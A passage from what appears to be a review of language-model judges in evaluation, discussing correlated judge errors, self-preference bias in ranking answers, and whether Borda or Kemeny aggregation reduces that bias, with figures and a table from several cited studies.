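Removing near-duplicate judges is simpler, but the company name is a poor way to find them. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro alone raised the nine-judge panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that family didn't explain shared errors in general, although on UltraFeedback the correlation was 0.19 higher within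 families.

A better test is whether two judges make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items, so the test set needn't be large. Without known answers we can measure only agreement, which may just mean that both judges are accurate. For example, two independent judges that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on 82 percent of yes-or-no questions.

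### Judges that rank their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown without names and in random order. To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

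All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places, so hiding names doesn't remove the bias. Judges also placed answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges outside the family did, though this figure includes each judge's own answer. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the outside judges' ranks can't be treated as a measure of medical quality either.

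One self-judgement in eight can change the Borda order. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. If each model's own vote were left out, their averages would be about 4.67 and 4.47, and they would change places.

The effect is clearer in some studies than in others. *CAREBench* found no strong sign that its judges favoured their own families. In *Magis-Bench*, GPT-5.1 ranked itself third, while the other three judges ranked it fourth or fifth. But each of those three ranked itself within one place of where the other judges ranked it.

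*LLMs Judge Themselves* tests whether combining the rankings removes self-preference. These are the average ranks of its six models on GenOverall, the set of general questions, where 1 is best:

| Model | Rank it gave itself | Rank from its peers | Kemeny, with self-judgements | Kemeny, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.31 | 2.43 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o (November) | 2.52 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 2.71 |
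| GPT-4o (May) | 3.63 | 3.73 | 3.48 | 3.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.02 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.21 | 4.07 | 4.21 | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o (August) | 4.15 | 4.34 | 4.60 | 4.52 |

On average, the models ranked themselves 0.43 places higher than their peers ranked them. Removing the self-judgements changed the Kemeny ranks by only 0.11 places and left the order the same. The order also stayed the same on the Chinese questions, but the winner changed on the maths questions. With self-judgements, the November version of GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.25 to 2.37, and without them Sonnet led by 2.33 to 2.51. Sonnet had ranked itself unusually low in maths, at 3.22 on average, while its peers ranked it at 2.55.

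Most of the reduction in bias comes from having six judges, although the paper credits the Kemeny rule. A model's own vote is one of six, so if we average the ranks, as the Borda count does, a bias of 0.43 places in that vote moves the average by only 0.07, less than the 0.11 for the Kemeny ranks.

The six models also come from only two companies, with three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models. Removing a model's own vote still leaves two judges from the same family on the panel, and any bias towards that family affects both Kemeny columns. Excluding the whole family would leave only three judges for each model, all from the other company. A fairer test would need models from several more companies.
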